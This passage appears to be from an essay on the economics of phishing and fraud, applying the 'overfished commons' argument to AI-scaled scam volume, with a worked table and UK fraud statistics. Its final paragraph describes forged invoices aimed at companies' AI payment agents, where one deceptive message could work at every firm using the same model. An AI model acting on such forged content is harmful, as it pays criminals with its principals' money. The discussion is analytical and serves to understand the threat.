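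Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argued that phishing pays badly for the same reason that fishing does in an overfished sea. Anyone can take part, and the stock of victims recovers slowly. Each offender sends more messages to raise his own income, but together they exhaust the people likely to respond. New offenders keep arriving until the average one earns no more than he could in his next best job. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports that the two researchers put the average phisher's income at hundreds of dollars a year. Herley added that automation lowers the return further because it lets more people take part.

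Suppose 100 offenders each send 10,000 messages a month at random to a population of 1 million, and 1,000 of those people would each lose $500 to the first offender who reached them. Each person gets one message on average, but some get several and others get none, so the offenders reach about 632 of the 1,000. The table shows what happens when AI lets every offender send ten times as many messages.

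| | Victims | Total takings | Takings per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 632 | $316,000 | $3,160 |
| Ten times the messages, same pool | 1,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| The same, after 58 more offenders join | 1,000 | $500,000 | $3,160 |
| Ten times the messages, but half the pool becomes wary | 500 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| Ten times the messages, and AI doubles the pool | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

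If the pool of potential victims stays the same size, ten times the effort brings in only 58 per cent more money, and new offenders soon take each existing offender's share of the gain. The public still loses $184,000 a month more than before. If the volume of messages makes people suspicious, every offender earns less than they did without AI.

Offenders would adopt AI anyway. If only one of the 100 adopted it, his takings would rise from $3,160 to about $30,400 a month, while each of the others would lose about $115. A forecaster who looked only at that first offender would greatly overestimate how much AI could raise the takings of the whole trade.

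British card fraud has roughly followed this pattern. The number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, but total losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million. UK Finance says security codes sent to the cardholder's phone have reduced how much a thief can take each time. Competition may also have contributed, but nobody knows how many thieves share the takings.

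Low pay does not necessarily keep people out of computer crime. When the paper appeared, Moriarty (2009), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, pointed out that less than the American minimum wage can be a good living in many countries. Similarly, if programmers lose their jobs to AI and their next best job pays less, they will accept a smaller income from crime, and the market will settle at a larger number of offenders.

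### Whether AI enlarges the pool

The argument is weakest if AI increases the number of potential victims as well as the number of messages. Translation lets a gang talk to people it could not have talked to before, and low-cost conversations make it worth targeting people it would not have bothered with. Ruth Ray of UK Finance said that AI helps criminals "make more of us vulnerable", according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

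Nobody seems to have measured how much the pool of potential victims has grown. In the first half of 2026, British cases of authorised fraud rose by 25 per cent, while the average loss fell by about 2 per cent. If too many offenders were competing for the same victims, extra effort should bring in few more, so the rise suggests that offenders have not yet run short of people to deceive. It could also mean that they have switched from card fraud, where cases fell.

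Companies' own AI agents could become a new kind of target. If the building firm lets an agent pay its invoices, the forged notice from the timber merchant has to deceive software instead of a bookkeeper. Bookkeepers differ in what deceives them, but if 5,000 firms use the same model, a message that works at one firm may work at all of them. The model's supplier could then fix the fault at every firm with one update, if somebody noticed the fraud in time.
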